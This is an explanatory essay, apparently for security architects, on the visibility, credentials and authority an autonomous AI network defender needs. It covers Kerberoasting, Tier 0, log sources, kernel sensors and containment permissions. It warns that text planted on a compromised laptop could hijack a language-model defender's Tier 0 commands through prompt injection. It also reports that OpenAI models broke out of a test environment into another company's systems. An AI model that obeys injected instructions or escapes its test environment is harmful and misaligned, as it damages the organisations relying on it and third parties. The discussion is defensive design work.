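# The Privileged Access an Autonomous Network Defender Needs

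## What a network defender does and what access means

An autonomous network defender, or defender agent, is an AI system that detects intrusions on a computer network and chooses or carries out the response. It might cut a laptop off from the network, disable an account, or hand the case to a person. Most of this work requires privileges, meaning permissions to read or change things that ordinary users cannot. Intruders want the same privileges, so installing a defender agent gives them another target. An organization therefore has to decide how much access it can withhold from the agent before the defense stops working.

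In larger organizations, a team called a security operations center (SOC) usually does this work. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analyzing and responding to incidents. Software now does parts of the job. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current autonomous defense agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks. These agents quickly choose a containment action or change a firewall rule, but they do badly when the network is unfamiliar or the decision depends on context. Language models can supply more of that context. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, already lists jobs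 AI may take on, including combining alerts into an account of the incident and running several response plans in parallel.

### The example network and its tools

A company might have 1,000 machines. Most are staff laptops, but two are domain controllers and one runs the production database, which stores the company's orders.

A domain controller stores and checks the accounts of a Windows network. When someone logs on to a laptop or opens a shared folder, a controller confirms who they are and which groups they belong to. Both controllers store the same account directory, Microsoft's Active Directory. Active Directory is the most widely used system of its kind in corporate networks, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts.

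An endpoint sensor runs on every machine, reports activity there and carries out response commands. Vendors sell this kind of product as endpoint detection and response (EDR). The commands come from a management console, a central service that can send them to every enrolled machine. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from the sensors, the controllers and the firewall, and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are prepared sequences of actions for a given kind of alert. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples of such actions.

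With a playbook, people decide how to respond before an alert arrives, whereas a defender agent examines the alert and decides what to do itself.

### One intrusion, from a laptop to a domain controller

An employee in sales opens an attachment in a phishing email, and the attacker's program starts running on the laptop with the employee's own permissions. It can read that person's files and mail but has no administrator rights anywhere else. The endpoint sensor records that a document launched a command shell, which then contacted an address no other machine in the company has ever contacted. The SOC now has to *detect* the intrusion by picking this alert out of the many that come from installers and administrators' scripts. MITRE rates endpoint data as generally more informative than network traffic for both spotting and confirming an intrusion. If an analyst isolates the laptop now, the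 intrusion is probably over, and one employee loses an afternoon of work.

Suppose nobody does. The attacker turns to the directory, which is open to inspection by design: as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, every ordinary user has enough permission to find weaknesses in it and exploit them. One common technique, Kerberoasting, goes after service accounts, the accounts under which programs run. It works like this:

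1. Any user may ask a domain controller for a ticket to a service. This is normal, and it is how people reach services at all.
2. The controller encrypts the ticket with a key that it derives from the service account's password.
3. The attacker copies the ticket and tries passwords against it until one fits. The guessing can take place on the attacker's own computers, where the company has no sensor.
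4. The attacker logs on as the service account.

The SOC now has to *investigate*, and the best evidence is now in the controllers' logs. Each controller logs an event for every ticket request it answers, and legitimate requests produce the same kind of event as the attacker's. The attacker's requests stand out by their pattern, in which one account requests tickets to many services within a short time or asks for an old form of encryption that is easier to crack. An analyst who sees only the laptop will miss this pattern, as will one whose SIEM receives logs from only some of the controllers. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organization that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and cannot see events on the other two. With only two controllers, forgetting one could hide the whole burst of requests.

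In the example network, the backup software runs under an account that someone long ago added to the Domain Admins group to make installation easier. The attacker cracks the account's password and logs on to a domain controller, as the backup account does every night. Whoever controls the directory has privileged access to every system and user it manages, and often to cloud accounts as well. The attacker can now get into the production database, even though nothing has happened on that server yet.

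To *contain* an intrusion is to stop it from spreading. Isolating the laptop is no longer enough, because the stolen password works from other machines. The SOC has to disable the backup account, which also stops the backups. It may also have to act on the controllers, and cutting off both controllers would interrupt logons across the company. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary behavior for an attack, isolate the systems involved and disrupt the services that depend on them.

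The last job is to *restore*. Restoring the laptop means wiping it and reinstalling its software. Restoring the directory can involve far more, because intruders can leave themselves ways back in that survive a normal clean-up, and sophisticated intruders have stayed for months or years. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that removing the most determined intruders can take anything from resetting every user's password to rebuilding the directory from scratch.

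The access the defender needs grows along the same path. In the first hour, it needed data from one sensor and the ability to send one command to one laptop. By the end, it needed the logs of both controllers and the power to disable an account in the Domain Admins group.

### Visibility, credentials, authority and autonomy

People tend to use "access" for three things an organization may give a defender agent. Visibility is the data about machines, accounts and traffic that the agent can read. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to prove its identity to other systems. Authority is the set of actions it may take.

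Organizations already grant human security operations centers (SOCs) authority separately from access. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out the SOC's function, scope and powers. A SOC that can collect every log in the company may still lack the authority to take the production database offline.

The difference between what a software agent's credentials allow and what the agent is authorized to do matters a good deal. Suppose company policy lets the defender agent isolate laptops and nothing else, but its credential for the management console works on all 1,000 machines. The policy limits the agent only as long as the agent follows it, and anyone who steals the credential gets access to all 1,000 machines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the same group of allied agencies, states that the privileges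 an organization assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

A credential's reach, the set of machines and accounts it can alter directly or through others, can also extend well beyond its listed permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To find out whether a user, O'Hara, has any way to access a certain file, one must check O'Hara's permission on the file, then whether O'Hara may change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on up the chain. The backup account may have had no permission on the production database, but as a domain administrator it could give itself one.

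Autonomy is how far the agent may use its authority without a person's approval, and it can be set separately from that authority. An agent might have authority to disable any account in the company but need an analyst's approval each time. Another might isolate laptops without approval but have no power over accounts. Both settings are reasonable. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed the danger to the combination of autonomy, tool access and operational privileges. An organization can therefore limit any of the three. But limiting autonomy does little about credential theft if the approval step is in the agent's own software, because a thief who uses the credential directly bypasses that step.

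### Least privilege, and why a defender strains it

The standard advice on how much access to grant also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Their principle of least privilege says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do when something goes wrong. They added that when fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to audit after a misuse.

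The principle is most useful for accounts like the backup account, whose job was fixed at installation. It needed to copy files and directory data on a schedule, not to administer every account in the company. If the company had kept it out of Domain Admins, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises for service accounts, the attacker would have gained much less by cracking its password.

A defender agent has no fixed set of tasks. It may need to isolate a laptop in sales today and disable a forgotten account next month. No one can list these tasks in advance, because the attacker chooses where the intrusion happens. An attacker who learns that the agent has no power over some machine has a good reason to work from that machine. The privileges the agent might need over a year therefore cover nearly the whole network, even though a given incident may require access to only one laptop and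 two accounts. This makes the principle of least privilege easy to apply to a single incident but not much help in deciding what access the agent should have over the year.

Saltzer and Schroeder would probably not have been troubled by this. They wrote that their principles serve best as warnings. A design that violates one needs careful review to make sure someone has accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. Another of their principles, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different parties for an action, so that no single accident or deception is enough. An organization that cannot keep a defender's privileges small can still apply this principle to the most dangerous ones.

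Current official advice is stricter. In *Careful adoption*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organizations never to grant agentic AI broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use it only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out a defender agent with any power over a domain controller. Yet *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* foresees AI that executes response playbooks at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions. In that paper, the Directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a sales laptop fits that description. Disabling the backup account at three in the morning is harder to classify. The action is narrow and an administrator can undo it in a minute, but it also interrupts the backups the company would rely on if the attack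 succeeded.

### Tier 0

Some machines and accounts need stricter protection than the rest because anyone who controls them can control everything else. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* sorts administrators by what they manage, with tier 0 for domain administrators, tier 1 for administrators of ordinary servers, and tier 2 for user workstations. A domain administrator may not log on to a workstation, because logging on can leave credentials on the machine. An intruder who controlled a laptop could wait for a domain administrator to log on to fix it, then copy those credentials.

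Tier 0 includes the domain controllers, but the Australian Signals Directorate also counts backup servers and the server that links the directory to Microsoft's cloud accounts. This follows what the IT publication Petri calls the clean source principle, which says that anything that controls an object must be at least as trustworthy as the object, because the object's security depends on it. A backup server, for instance, can hold a copy of the whole directory.

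The same reasoning applies to security tools. Suppose commands from the management console can make the endpoint sensor on each domain controller run programs with full rights. Whoever controls the console can then create a new domain administrator and use that account to control the database server and every laptop. The console is therefore a Tier 0 system, even if the company bought it to look after laptops. If the defender agent can issue those commands, then its credentials, the server it runs on, and the accounts of the people who can change its instructions are also Tier 0. They need to be guarded as strictly as the controllers, because otherwise an attacker could target the agent instead.

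Microsoft has since widened the model. In its *Design an enterprise access architecture*, Tier 0 becomes the "control plane", which covers identity systems and central access enforcement in the cloud and on the company's premises, and AI agents are among the access paths that an organization must govern. Lower tiers must still never control higher ones. A defender agent makes this rule harder to keep because it has to read data from laptops all day, including laptops that an attacker already controls. Reading that data is fairly safe for an ordinary log collector, but an attacker can plant text that a language model mistakes for instructions, which is called prompt injection. If the model can run Tier 0 commands, an attacker could use a file on the sales laptop to reach the domain controllers.

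The company could keep its agent out of Tier 0 by not letting it run commands on the two controllers or control privileged accounts. That agent could still have isolated the laptop in the first hour, but once the attacker had logged on as the backup account, the agent could only have called someone.

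## What the defender must be able to see

The intrusion left evidence first on the sales laptop and then in the domain controllers' logs. If the attacker had moved on to the company's mail or cloud accounts, the evidence there would have been in other logs. A defender agent therefore needs several kinds of data, and it needs a separate permission to collect each one.

### The main sources of evidence

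Endpoint sensors give the most detailed records. Sysmon, a free logging tool from Microsoft, records process starts, network connections and, if an administrator enables it, DNS queries, which turn a site's name into an address. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of finding unapproved AI agents on company machines, suggests a rule that flags any process that looks up a language model service and then starts a shell. A similar rule could have caught the phishing attachment on the sales laptop. Without endpoint data, the SOC would miss this first step, when the intrusion is easiest to contain. Installing the sensor requires administrator rights on the machine.

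Sensors leave out a lot, partly because recording everything would produce too much data. Trend Micro's sensor logs new and modified files by default, but it logs file openings, file deletions and new local accounts only in a "hypersensitive mode". With the standard settings, the SOC would see the attacker save a new program on the laptop but would not see them open the sales team's price list. Sensors also cannot monitor some places where an intruder's program could hide. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists virtual machines, containers, the Linux environment built into Windows, and anything that runs entirely in the cloud.

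Domain controllers record who logged on, from which machine, and who asked for tickets to which services. Without these records, the SOC would miss the Kerberoasting and the backup account logging on from a sales laptop instead of the backup server. A domain administrator must first turn on the right audit settings. After that, reading the logs requires few privileges, because Windows has a built-in group, Event Log Readers, for accounts that only read logs. However, Microsoft's setup instructions for automatic attack disruption, which contains machines and accounts without waiting for an analyst, call for a sensor on the domain controller. By default, this sensor acts as LocalSystem, an account with nearly complete control of the machine. The sensor uses that control, which it would not need for reading logs, to disable accounts.

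Network flow records are coarser, giving the two addresses in a conversation, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) includes flow records, firewall logs and packet captures (full recordings of traffic) among the data for testing AI agents in a SOC. Routers and firewalls can send flow records to a central collector. Setting this up requires administrator rights on that equipment but not on the laptops, so flow records are useful for machines without a sensor. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using AI to search network data for machines that nobody is monitoring. If the attacker had moved from the laptop to a forgotten print server, flow records might have been the only sign of it. They would have shown the print server contacting a domain controller, but not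 which program was responsible.

Mail has its own audit log. An attacker with the employee's password can read the messages from anywhere, without touching the laptop. For attack disruption, Microsoft requires the log to record at least access to messages, changes to inbox rules, and three ways of deleting mail. The rules matter because an intruder who sends fake invoices from the employee's account can add a rule that hides the replies. Without this log, the SOC may learn of the fraud only when a customer complains. The company must also keep its mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud and approve a connector to its Microsoft 365 service, with every option selected.

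An attacker with a stolen cloud password may never touch any of the company's 1,000 machines. The sign-in then appears only in the identity service's log, and the attacker's later actions appear in the cloud provider's activity log. The defender needs a separate connector for each service to read its log. Microsoft offers connectors for Okta, which handles sign-ins for many companies, and for Amazon's cloud, AWS. It also tells customers that deploying more of its products gives greater protection. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice, but a detection that relies on cloud data cannot work without the product that collects it.

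### What happens when logs are missing

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a defender agent loses when some of its data is missing, using language models as investigators. They drew 56 attacks from 6,217 reports on sophisticated intruders and rebuilt each as a set of logs, with the attack hidden among ordinary activity. Fewer than 7 records in 10,000 belonged to an attack.

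They then prepared up to seven versions of each attack. One version kept every log, one kept only endpoint logs, and one kept only network logs. Others kept some logs for less time, kept only a sample of the records, or removed the records that proved one particular action, as an intruder might do to hide it. For comparison, one version removed the same number of harmless records.

The model received three leads, only one of which came from the attack. It searched the logs with read-only tools and wrote a report that cited individual records. An attack action counted as supported only if the cited records together established it. This test is demanding because, with full logs, 70.1% of the actions needed at least two records. For example, the record of a new file might identify the program that created it only by a process number, so the model also had to find the record that linked this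 number to the program.

Across eleven models, the searches found enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could establish, but the final reports cited enough for only 25.0%. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the models did not find or did not cite evidence that was in the logs.

When Wang and colleagues kept only the endpoint logs, the cited share fell by just 1.6 percentage points, but this small drop is weak support for collecting endpoint data alone. Of the actions that reports had supported with full logs, 35.5% lost that support, even though the endpoint logs still contained enough evidence for them. Gains on other actions offset most of this loss. The models ran afresh in each condition, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The score also leaves out actions that could not be established from the remaining logs, which are the ones for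 which the missing logs matter most.

Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, limited to actions whose registered evidence was the same in both versions. Support still fell in all four agent frameworks they tried. But software generated the logs, and the main comparisons used only ten of the 56 attacks, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real company.

Real logs also have gaps for ordinary reasons. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for tracing attacks back to their origin, reports that collectors sometimes filter or merge file records too aggressively because there are so many of them. Logs from virtual or external devices may never arrive. Sometimes the logs contain only a process number and a file's fingerprint. Analysts often fill these gaps using command lines and file paths, or infer missing details from older records.

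There is less evidence about how missing data affects the response. Simulated networks can give a defender an unrealistically good view. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) points out that one widely used simulator shows the defender every attacker action by default. In the same simulator, *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) found that a history of suspicious events raised a defender's score by 12% and information about access to decoys raised it by 11%. None of these experiments took place on a live company network.

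### Why sensors run with so much privilege

Most programs run in user mode, where the operating system limits what they can access. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and code that runs there can observe or change almost anything on the machine. Many endpoint sensors include a kernel driver, which is software loaded into the kernel.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security tools use drivers. A driver can see activity across the whole system, and it can load early enough in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It may be faster at inspecting heavy traffic, and it is harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights. A driver can also register with Windows to be notified when a program tries to create a process or a file, and can then block the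 attempt.

Where an event is recorded also affects how far the defender can trust the record. The security company Elastic warns that some Windows logging happens inside the process being monitored. An attacker who controls that process can easily interfere with the log. Logging in the kernel prevents this when the attacker controls only an ordinary program.

How much of this could move to user mode is disputed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that some of it cannot. Its most specific example is ransomware that encrypts files through paging I/O, the transfers Windows uses to move data between memory and disk. A user-mode program can hardly supervise these transfers, because Windows may have moved part of that program to disk too. CrowdStrike is defending its own design here, and a fault in its kernel driver caused the worldwide outage of July 2024. But it also concedes that Windows can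 now run a security service as a protected process, which even an administrator cannot easily stop, and that Windows offers event logs that are harder to tamper with.

The outage showed the risk of kernel access. An ordinary program can restart after it fails, but a failure in the kernel can bring down the whole machine. Microsoft requires vendors to sign and test their drivers. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows architecture specialist quoted by Geller in Cybersecurity Dive, considers these requirements useful but "not bulletproof". Microsoft recommends a small driver that only collects data and enforces decisions, with the rest of the product running in user mode.

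Other operating systems already give vendors alternatives to writing their own drivers. Apple's Endpoint Security framework for macOS reports file and process events to security products, and Elastic notes that some of these events let the product block an action before it happens. Linux has eBPF, which lets a program load small pieces of code into the kernel after a built-in checker confirms they are safe. CrowdStrike uses both. eBPF lets a vendor do much of its monitoring, and on newer systems some of its blocking, without its own kernel module. But the checker limits how complex the code can be, so heavier analysis has to run in user mode. An eBPF sensor is less likely to crash the machine than one with its own kernel module, but it is still highly privileged, since loading eBPF code for security monitoring normally requires administrator-level rights.

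### How far Microsoft has moved security products out of the kernel

Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 to discuss making Windows more reliable. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors a private preview of a new platform that would let their products run outside the kernel. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

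Microsoft's *What's next*, which announced that release, describes how a security product in user mode can have Windows report certain kinds of activity and block them. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the system's internal resources. If a product's rule causes trouble at startup, Windows has ways to recover.

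Few companies will be using it yet. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due to adopt the platform in the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also expects to have a preview for its own Defender. ESET plans to adopt it in February, while SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI say only that they will do so in the first half of 2027. Adopting the platform does not necessarily mean removing a driver. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes it as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have.

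The platform still depends on kernel code. DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered it in *WESP* and found a Microsoft driver that monitors 45 types of event. Security products send this driver rules, which it can use to block new processes, file operations and registry changes. Windows accepts these rules only from specially authorized, protected processes. Vendors no longer need their own kernel code for these tasks, which should make crashes less likely. But their products can still stop programs across the machine, so anyone who takes over one of these products gains much the same power as before.

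Neither Microsoft's list of what the platform covers nor DbgMan's includes network traffic, which many vendors collect with kernel drivers. The November release was for Windows 11, but domain controllers run Windows Server. In the example company, the staff laptops could begin to change over in 2027, but the two domain controllers would have to wait.

### Reading the data is a privilege too

The defender agent does not need this kernel access itself. The sensors can send their records to the SIEM, where the agent can search them through a search-only account. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment worked this way and could not change the logs or what the sensors collected. Someone who stole such an account could read a great deal but could not switch off a sensor.

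This separation breaks down when the SIEM lacks something the agent needs, such as a copy of a suspicious file from the laptop or more detailed logs from one server. To get either, the agent has to make a sensor do something, so it needs permission to act as well as to see. Some products use the same credential to collect data and to disable accounts, as Microsoft's domain controller sensor does by default. If the agent works through one of these, the company has to restore the separation in the permissions it gives the agent.

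Even a read-only account can be dangerous if an attacker takes it over, because the records it can read would help the attacker plan an intrusion. Administrators sometimes type passwords into commands, and a sensor that records full command lines will record those too. Logon records show which machines the domain administrators use. Flow records show which servers the rest of the company depends on, and comparing them with the list of sensors reveals which machines have no sensor.

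The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario, meant to show the benefits of AI, in which a company's own testers give a model broad permissions to read about its systems, accounts and vulnerabilities. The model finds that an attacker could combine a harmless-looking misconfiguration, excessive permissions and a minor software flaw to gain privileges and move through the network. The Directorate also suggests that AI could review logs for things an intruder could do without triggering an alert. An intruder who stole the defender agent's read access could look for the same attack routes and gaps in alerting.

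The data is also personal, since endpoint and sign-in logs show when people work and which programs they use. Reading a mailbox's audit log is less intrusive than reading the mailbox, because the log can show that someone opened 400 messages without revealing what was in them. But the agent may need to read a message to judge whether it is phishing, and permission to read any employee's mail is one of the most sensitive a company can grant. Network traffic can reveal personal information even when it is encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a technique called Whisper Leak, which worked across 28 language models and infers the topic of a person's questions to a model from the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

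For these reasons, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to restrict the data they expose to AI systems. Each additional source is also another opening for prompt injection. But hiding data may weaken detection. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) measured this for one narrow task, deciding whether attacks on different AI agents belonged to the same campaign. Its score, AUC, is the chance that a related pair of sessions ranks above an unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

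| Data available | Main dataset | LangGraph agents | OpenClaw agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.818 | 0.664 | 0.704 |
| Prompts hidden | 0.784 | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| Tool inputs and outputs hidden | 0.819 | 0.666 | 0.653 |
| Half of the events removed | 0.757 | 0.647 | 0.701 |

Hiding the prompts, which are probably the most personal part of these logs, lowered the score in all three datasets. On the two agent frameworks, LangGraph and OpenClaw, it lowered the score more than discarding half of the events did. Hiding the agents' tool inputs and outputs barely changed the score in two of the datasets but lowered it somewhat in the third. A company could therefore hide some fields from its defender agent without lowering the score much, but it would have to test which ones on its own data.

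## How containment works and the privilege each action needs

A defender agent usually cuts off a machine or an account by sending a request to a management console. A program with far greater rights, such as an endpoint sensor, then does the work. The company therefore has to consider both what the agent may request and what that program can do. For some actions, the agent's permission covers only one narrow change, but for others it lets the agent do everything that program can.

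Microsoft publishes detailed instructions for two products of this kind. Defender for Endpoint has a sensor on laptops and servers, and Defender for Identity has one on domain controllers. A vendor's instructions are good evidence of how an action works and which permissions it needs, but they cannot show how often the action stops an intruder.

### Isolating a machine through its own sensor

To isolate the sales laptop, an analyst or the defender agent sends a request to the console. The console checks the requester's permission and passes the command to the laptop's sensor, which blocks nearly all network traffic. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the laptop keeps its connection to Defender's cloud service, so the SOC can keep monitoring it and later lift the isolation. If the laptop is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. Red Canary,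 which runs security operations for other companies, describes a similar design in *Contain Threats with Network Isolation*, in which requests for offline machines wait in a queue.

A program needs only Microsoft's Machine.Isolate permission to request isolation. A person needs the "Active remediation actions" role and access to the group of machines that includes the laptop. Neither needs an administrator password for the laptop, because the sensor already has the rights to block the laptop's traffic.

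Isolation can go wrong in several ways. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN loses contact with Defender's service once isolated. Some machines behind a web proxy may not recover from isolation, and Microsoft recommends a selective form for them. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V also cuts off every virtual machine on it. On Linux, isolation ends when an administrator adds or changes a rule in the machine's built-in firewall, and an intruder with administrator rights could presumably end it the same way.

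Microsoft gives a timeline for one automatic isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET. Defender cut the attacker off from the machine 128 seconds after the first alerts. It took 102 seconds to decide on isolation, 14 to start the response and 12 to complete it. Because the decision took most of that time, a faster isolation command would have saved little. Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, so it doesn't show how fast isolation typically is. The 128 seconds also exclude the time before the alerts, and the timeline shows that the employee opened the malicious file earlier that morning.

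### Containing a machine that has no sensor

The forgotten print server has no sensor to block its traffic, so Defender can instruct the sensors on other machines to block traffic to and from it. Microsoft calls this containing a device. The instruction can take up to five minutes to reach those machines. If the print server changes its address, the sensors start blocking the new one.

This protects only machines that have a sensor and run a supported version of Windows. The attacker could still move from the print server to another forgotten machine, or send stolen files to the internet if no firewall blocks it. If a router is the only way out of an office, containing it cuts off every protected machine there. Microsoft warns analysts before they contain a router, and advises against containing more than 100 devices at a time because that may slow the protected machines.

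The Machine.Isolate permission also covers this action. According to Microsoft, when a program tries to isolate a machine that Defender does not manage, Defender contains it instead. A company that lets its agent isolate laptops therefore also lets it contain printers and routers, so the agent should make the same check for routers that an analyst would.

### Blocking an account at every endpoint

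Once the attacker has the backup account's password, the SOC has to stop the account as well as the laptop. One way is to have every sensor refuse it. Microsoft calls this containing a user and describes four controls:

- The machine refuses some or all sign-ins by the account.
- It blocks the account from opening or changing its files over the network, which can prevent ransomware on another machine from encrypting them.
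- It blocks selected remote procedure calls, which programs use to run functions on other machines and intruders use to steal passwords or start programs.
- It disconnects sessions that the account has already opened.

Containing an account leaves it enabled in the directory, but the protected machines stop accepting it. Microsoft justifies this design by arguing that an intruder who controls a domain controller can re-enable a disabled account. A rule on each laptop and server does not depend on the directory, and works even against a member of Domain Admins. The argument is weaker on the domain controllers themselves, because containment there changes a Group Policy, a set of Windows settings that the controllers share and a domain administrator can edit.

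Two incidents from 2023, both of which Microsoft reports as successes, give some idea of the method's limits. In both, the attackers worked from machines without sensors. In June, attackers using the Akira ransomware targeted an engineering company. Defender contained the account they were using and the other accounts they tried later that day. In August, attackers reset the password of a medical research lab's default domain administrator account at about four in the morning. Defender contained that account, but the SOC still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account in the directory.

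Containing a user also differs from isolation in that only Microsoft's automatic system can currently order it, so there is no permission that another company's defender agent could request. Undoing it requires the Global Administrator role, one of the most powerful in Microsoft's cloud, which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies. If nobody undoes it, the containment ends within five days.

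### Disabling an account in the directory

Disabling an account in Active Directory sets a flag in its userAccountControl field. A domain controller then refuses new logons and copies the change to the other controllers. The account can no longer log on to any machine that relies on the directory, including those without sensors. But tickets already issued may keep working for hours, so the SOC may also have to end open sessions.

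With Defender for Identity, an analyst requests an action in Microsoft's portal. Microsoft says the portal first confirms that the analyst's role allows the action, and the sensor on the domain controller then makes the change, by default as LocalSystem. The analyst never receives LocalSystem's rights and can only choose from a short list of actions, which for Active Directory are disabling an account, enabling it or forcing a password change.

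LocalSystem grants far more privilege than this job requires. Microsoft's *Using the LocalSystem Account as a Service Logon Account* advises software developers never to run services as LocalSystem on a domain controller. Such a service has unrestricted access to Active Directory, so a bug in it or an attack on it could damage the entire company network. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for All Services* gave the same warning in the Windows 2000 era. Microsoft nevertheless recommends LocalSystem for its own sensor.

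Customers with version 2 of the sensor can choose an account with narrower permissions, called a group managed service account, whose password Windows creates and changes automatically. To disable users, this account needs permission only to read and write userAccountControl. To force password resets, it also needs permission to reset passwords and to read and write the date of the last password change. Microsoft warns against using this account on other servers, because an intruder there could retrieve its password and start disabling accounts. Version 3 of the sensor always uses LocalSystem.

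The narrower account might not be able to disable the backup account in the example network. Active Directory protects members of Domain Admins by turning off inherited permissions, and the narrower account normally gets its rights by inheritance. In a test on the security blog jeffreyappel.nl, Defender could disable a test administrator only when inheritance was on. The company could grant the rights directly on administrators' accounts. But if those rights included password resets, the narrower account would belong in Tier 0, because anyone who took it over could reset a domain administrator's password and log on as that person.

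Leaving administrators out also has a drawback, since evicting an intruder may require disabling their accounts. The American cybersecurity agency CISA includes disabling privileged accounts among its eviction measures in *Disable On-Premise Active Directory (AD) Accounts with Privileged Roles in Entra ID* (2025). Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud directory. Many companies copy their Active Directory accounts into it, which may let an intruder use the same account in both places.

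### Blocking traffic on the network

The company can also block an intruder from its network equipment, which works whether or not the machine has a sensor.

The agent can block an address by adding a firewall rule that drops matching traffic. This could cut the sales laptop's connection to the attacker's server, although the attacker can switch to a new address. It would not stop the laptop from attacking a domain controller if traffic between them never crosses the firewall. Removing the rule undoes the block. A credential that can add rules can often change or delete others as well, so someone who steals it might use it to open the network.

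Shutting a switch port is stronger containment. The switch stops carrying traffic from whatever is plugged into that port, and an intruder cannot reverse this from the disconnected machine, even with full control of it. But the machine's sensor is also disconnected, so the SOC can no longer collect evidence remotely. The agent has to find the right port, since some ports connect a whole floor of machines. It usually needs an administrator account on the switch, which may let whoever holds it copy traffic or move machines to another part of the network.

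A TCP reset breaks a single connection. Most network connections use TCP, which numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order. A monitoring device sends each end a forged packet that appears to come from the other. The packet carries a "close this connection" marker and the next number in the sequence, so the receiver accepts it and closes the connection. The device needs no account on either machine, but it must be able to see the traffic and send packets in time. The intruder's program can reconnect at once, and a reset does not affect connections that do not use TCP.

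### Stopping a process, opening a shell and rebuilding

Killing a process stops one program while the rest of the laptop keeps working. The sensor uses its high privileges to end the process through Windows. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists a command that stops a file from running and then deletes it. Defender can restore some quarantined files, but not the data the program held in memory, which may have included evidence. The attacker may also have configured Windows to restart the program.

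A remote shell lets someone type commands on a machine from elsewhere. Defender's remote shell, called live response, has basic commands that list processes and files or download a file, and advanced ones that run scripts and remove malicious items. To use it, a program needs the Machine.LiveResponse permission, which Microsoft lists separately from the isolation permission. In *Running a powershell script through a live response session*, a user on Microsoft's forum reported in 2022 that the shell runs as SYSTEM, another name for LocalSystem. This is only a user's report, but it fits how companies use the shell.

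There is no general way to undo actions taken through a remote shell. Microsoft provides an undo command for items that its own remediation command removed, but a script can change anything its account can change. Pressing Ctrl+C cancels a command only in the portal, and the command may continue on the machine. Sessions close after 30 minutes of inactivity, a command can run for 10 minutes, and a script can run for 30. These limits close forgotten sessions, but a script can create a domain administrator in far less time.

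A technician can rebuild a machine in person, or an administrator can start the rebuild from a device management system. Rebuilding usually removes malicious software that other actions missed, but it also destroys local files and evidence, so only a backup can undo it. An account that can remotely wipe the sales laptop can often wipe the other laptops too, or install software on them. Rebuilding a domain controller normally requires a domain administrator.

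The table compares these actions. Where a row names a Defender permission, other products may divide the permissions differently.

| Action | Credential the requester uses | Where it executes | Reach | How to undo it | What else the credential permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Machine.Isolate, or an analyst's response role | The machine's own sensor | Enrolled machines the requester can access | Release it in the console | Containing machines without sensors |
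| Contain a machine without a sensor | Machine.Isolate, or an analyst's response role | Sensors on other machines | Devices those machines connect to | Release it in the console | Isolating enrolled machines |
| Block an account at every endpoint | None available to customers; Microsoft's system starts it | Sensors on supported Windows machines | Any account, including domain administrators | Global Administrator, or expiry within five days | Nothing, as customers cannot request it |
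| Disable an account through Defender for Identity | Analyst's response role | Domain controller, as LocalSystem by default | Accounts in the directory | Enable the account | Enabling accounts and forcing password changes |
| Add a firewall rule | Firewall administrator account or key | Firewall | Traffic that crosses the firewall | Remove the rule | Often, opening blocked routes |
| Shut a switch port | Switch administrator account | Switch | Everything connected through the port | Turn the port on | Often, copying or redirecting traffic |
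| Send a TCP reset | Control of a monitoring device | Monitoring device | TCP connections the device can see | The program reconnects | Reading traffic and breaking other connections |
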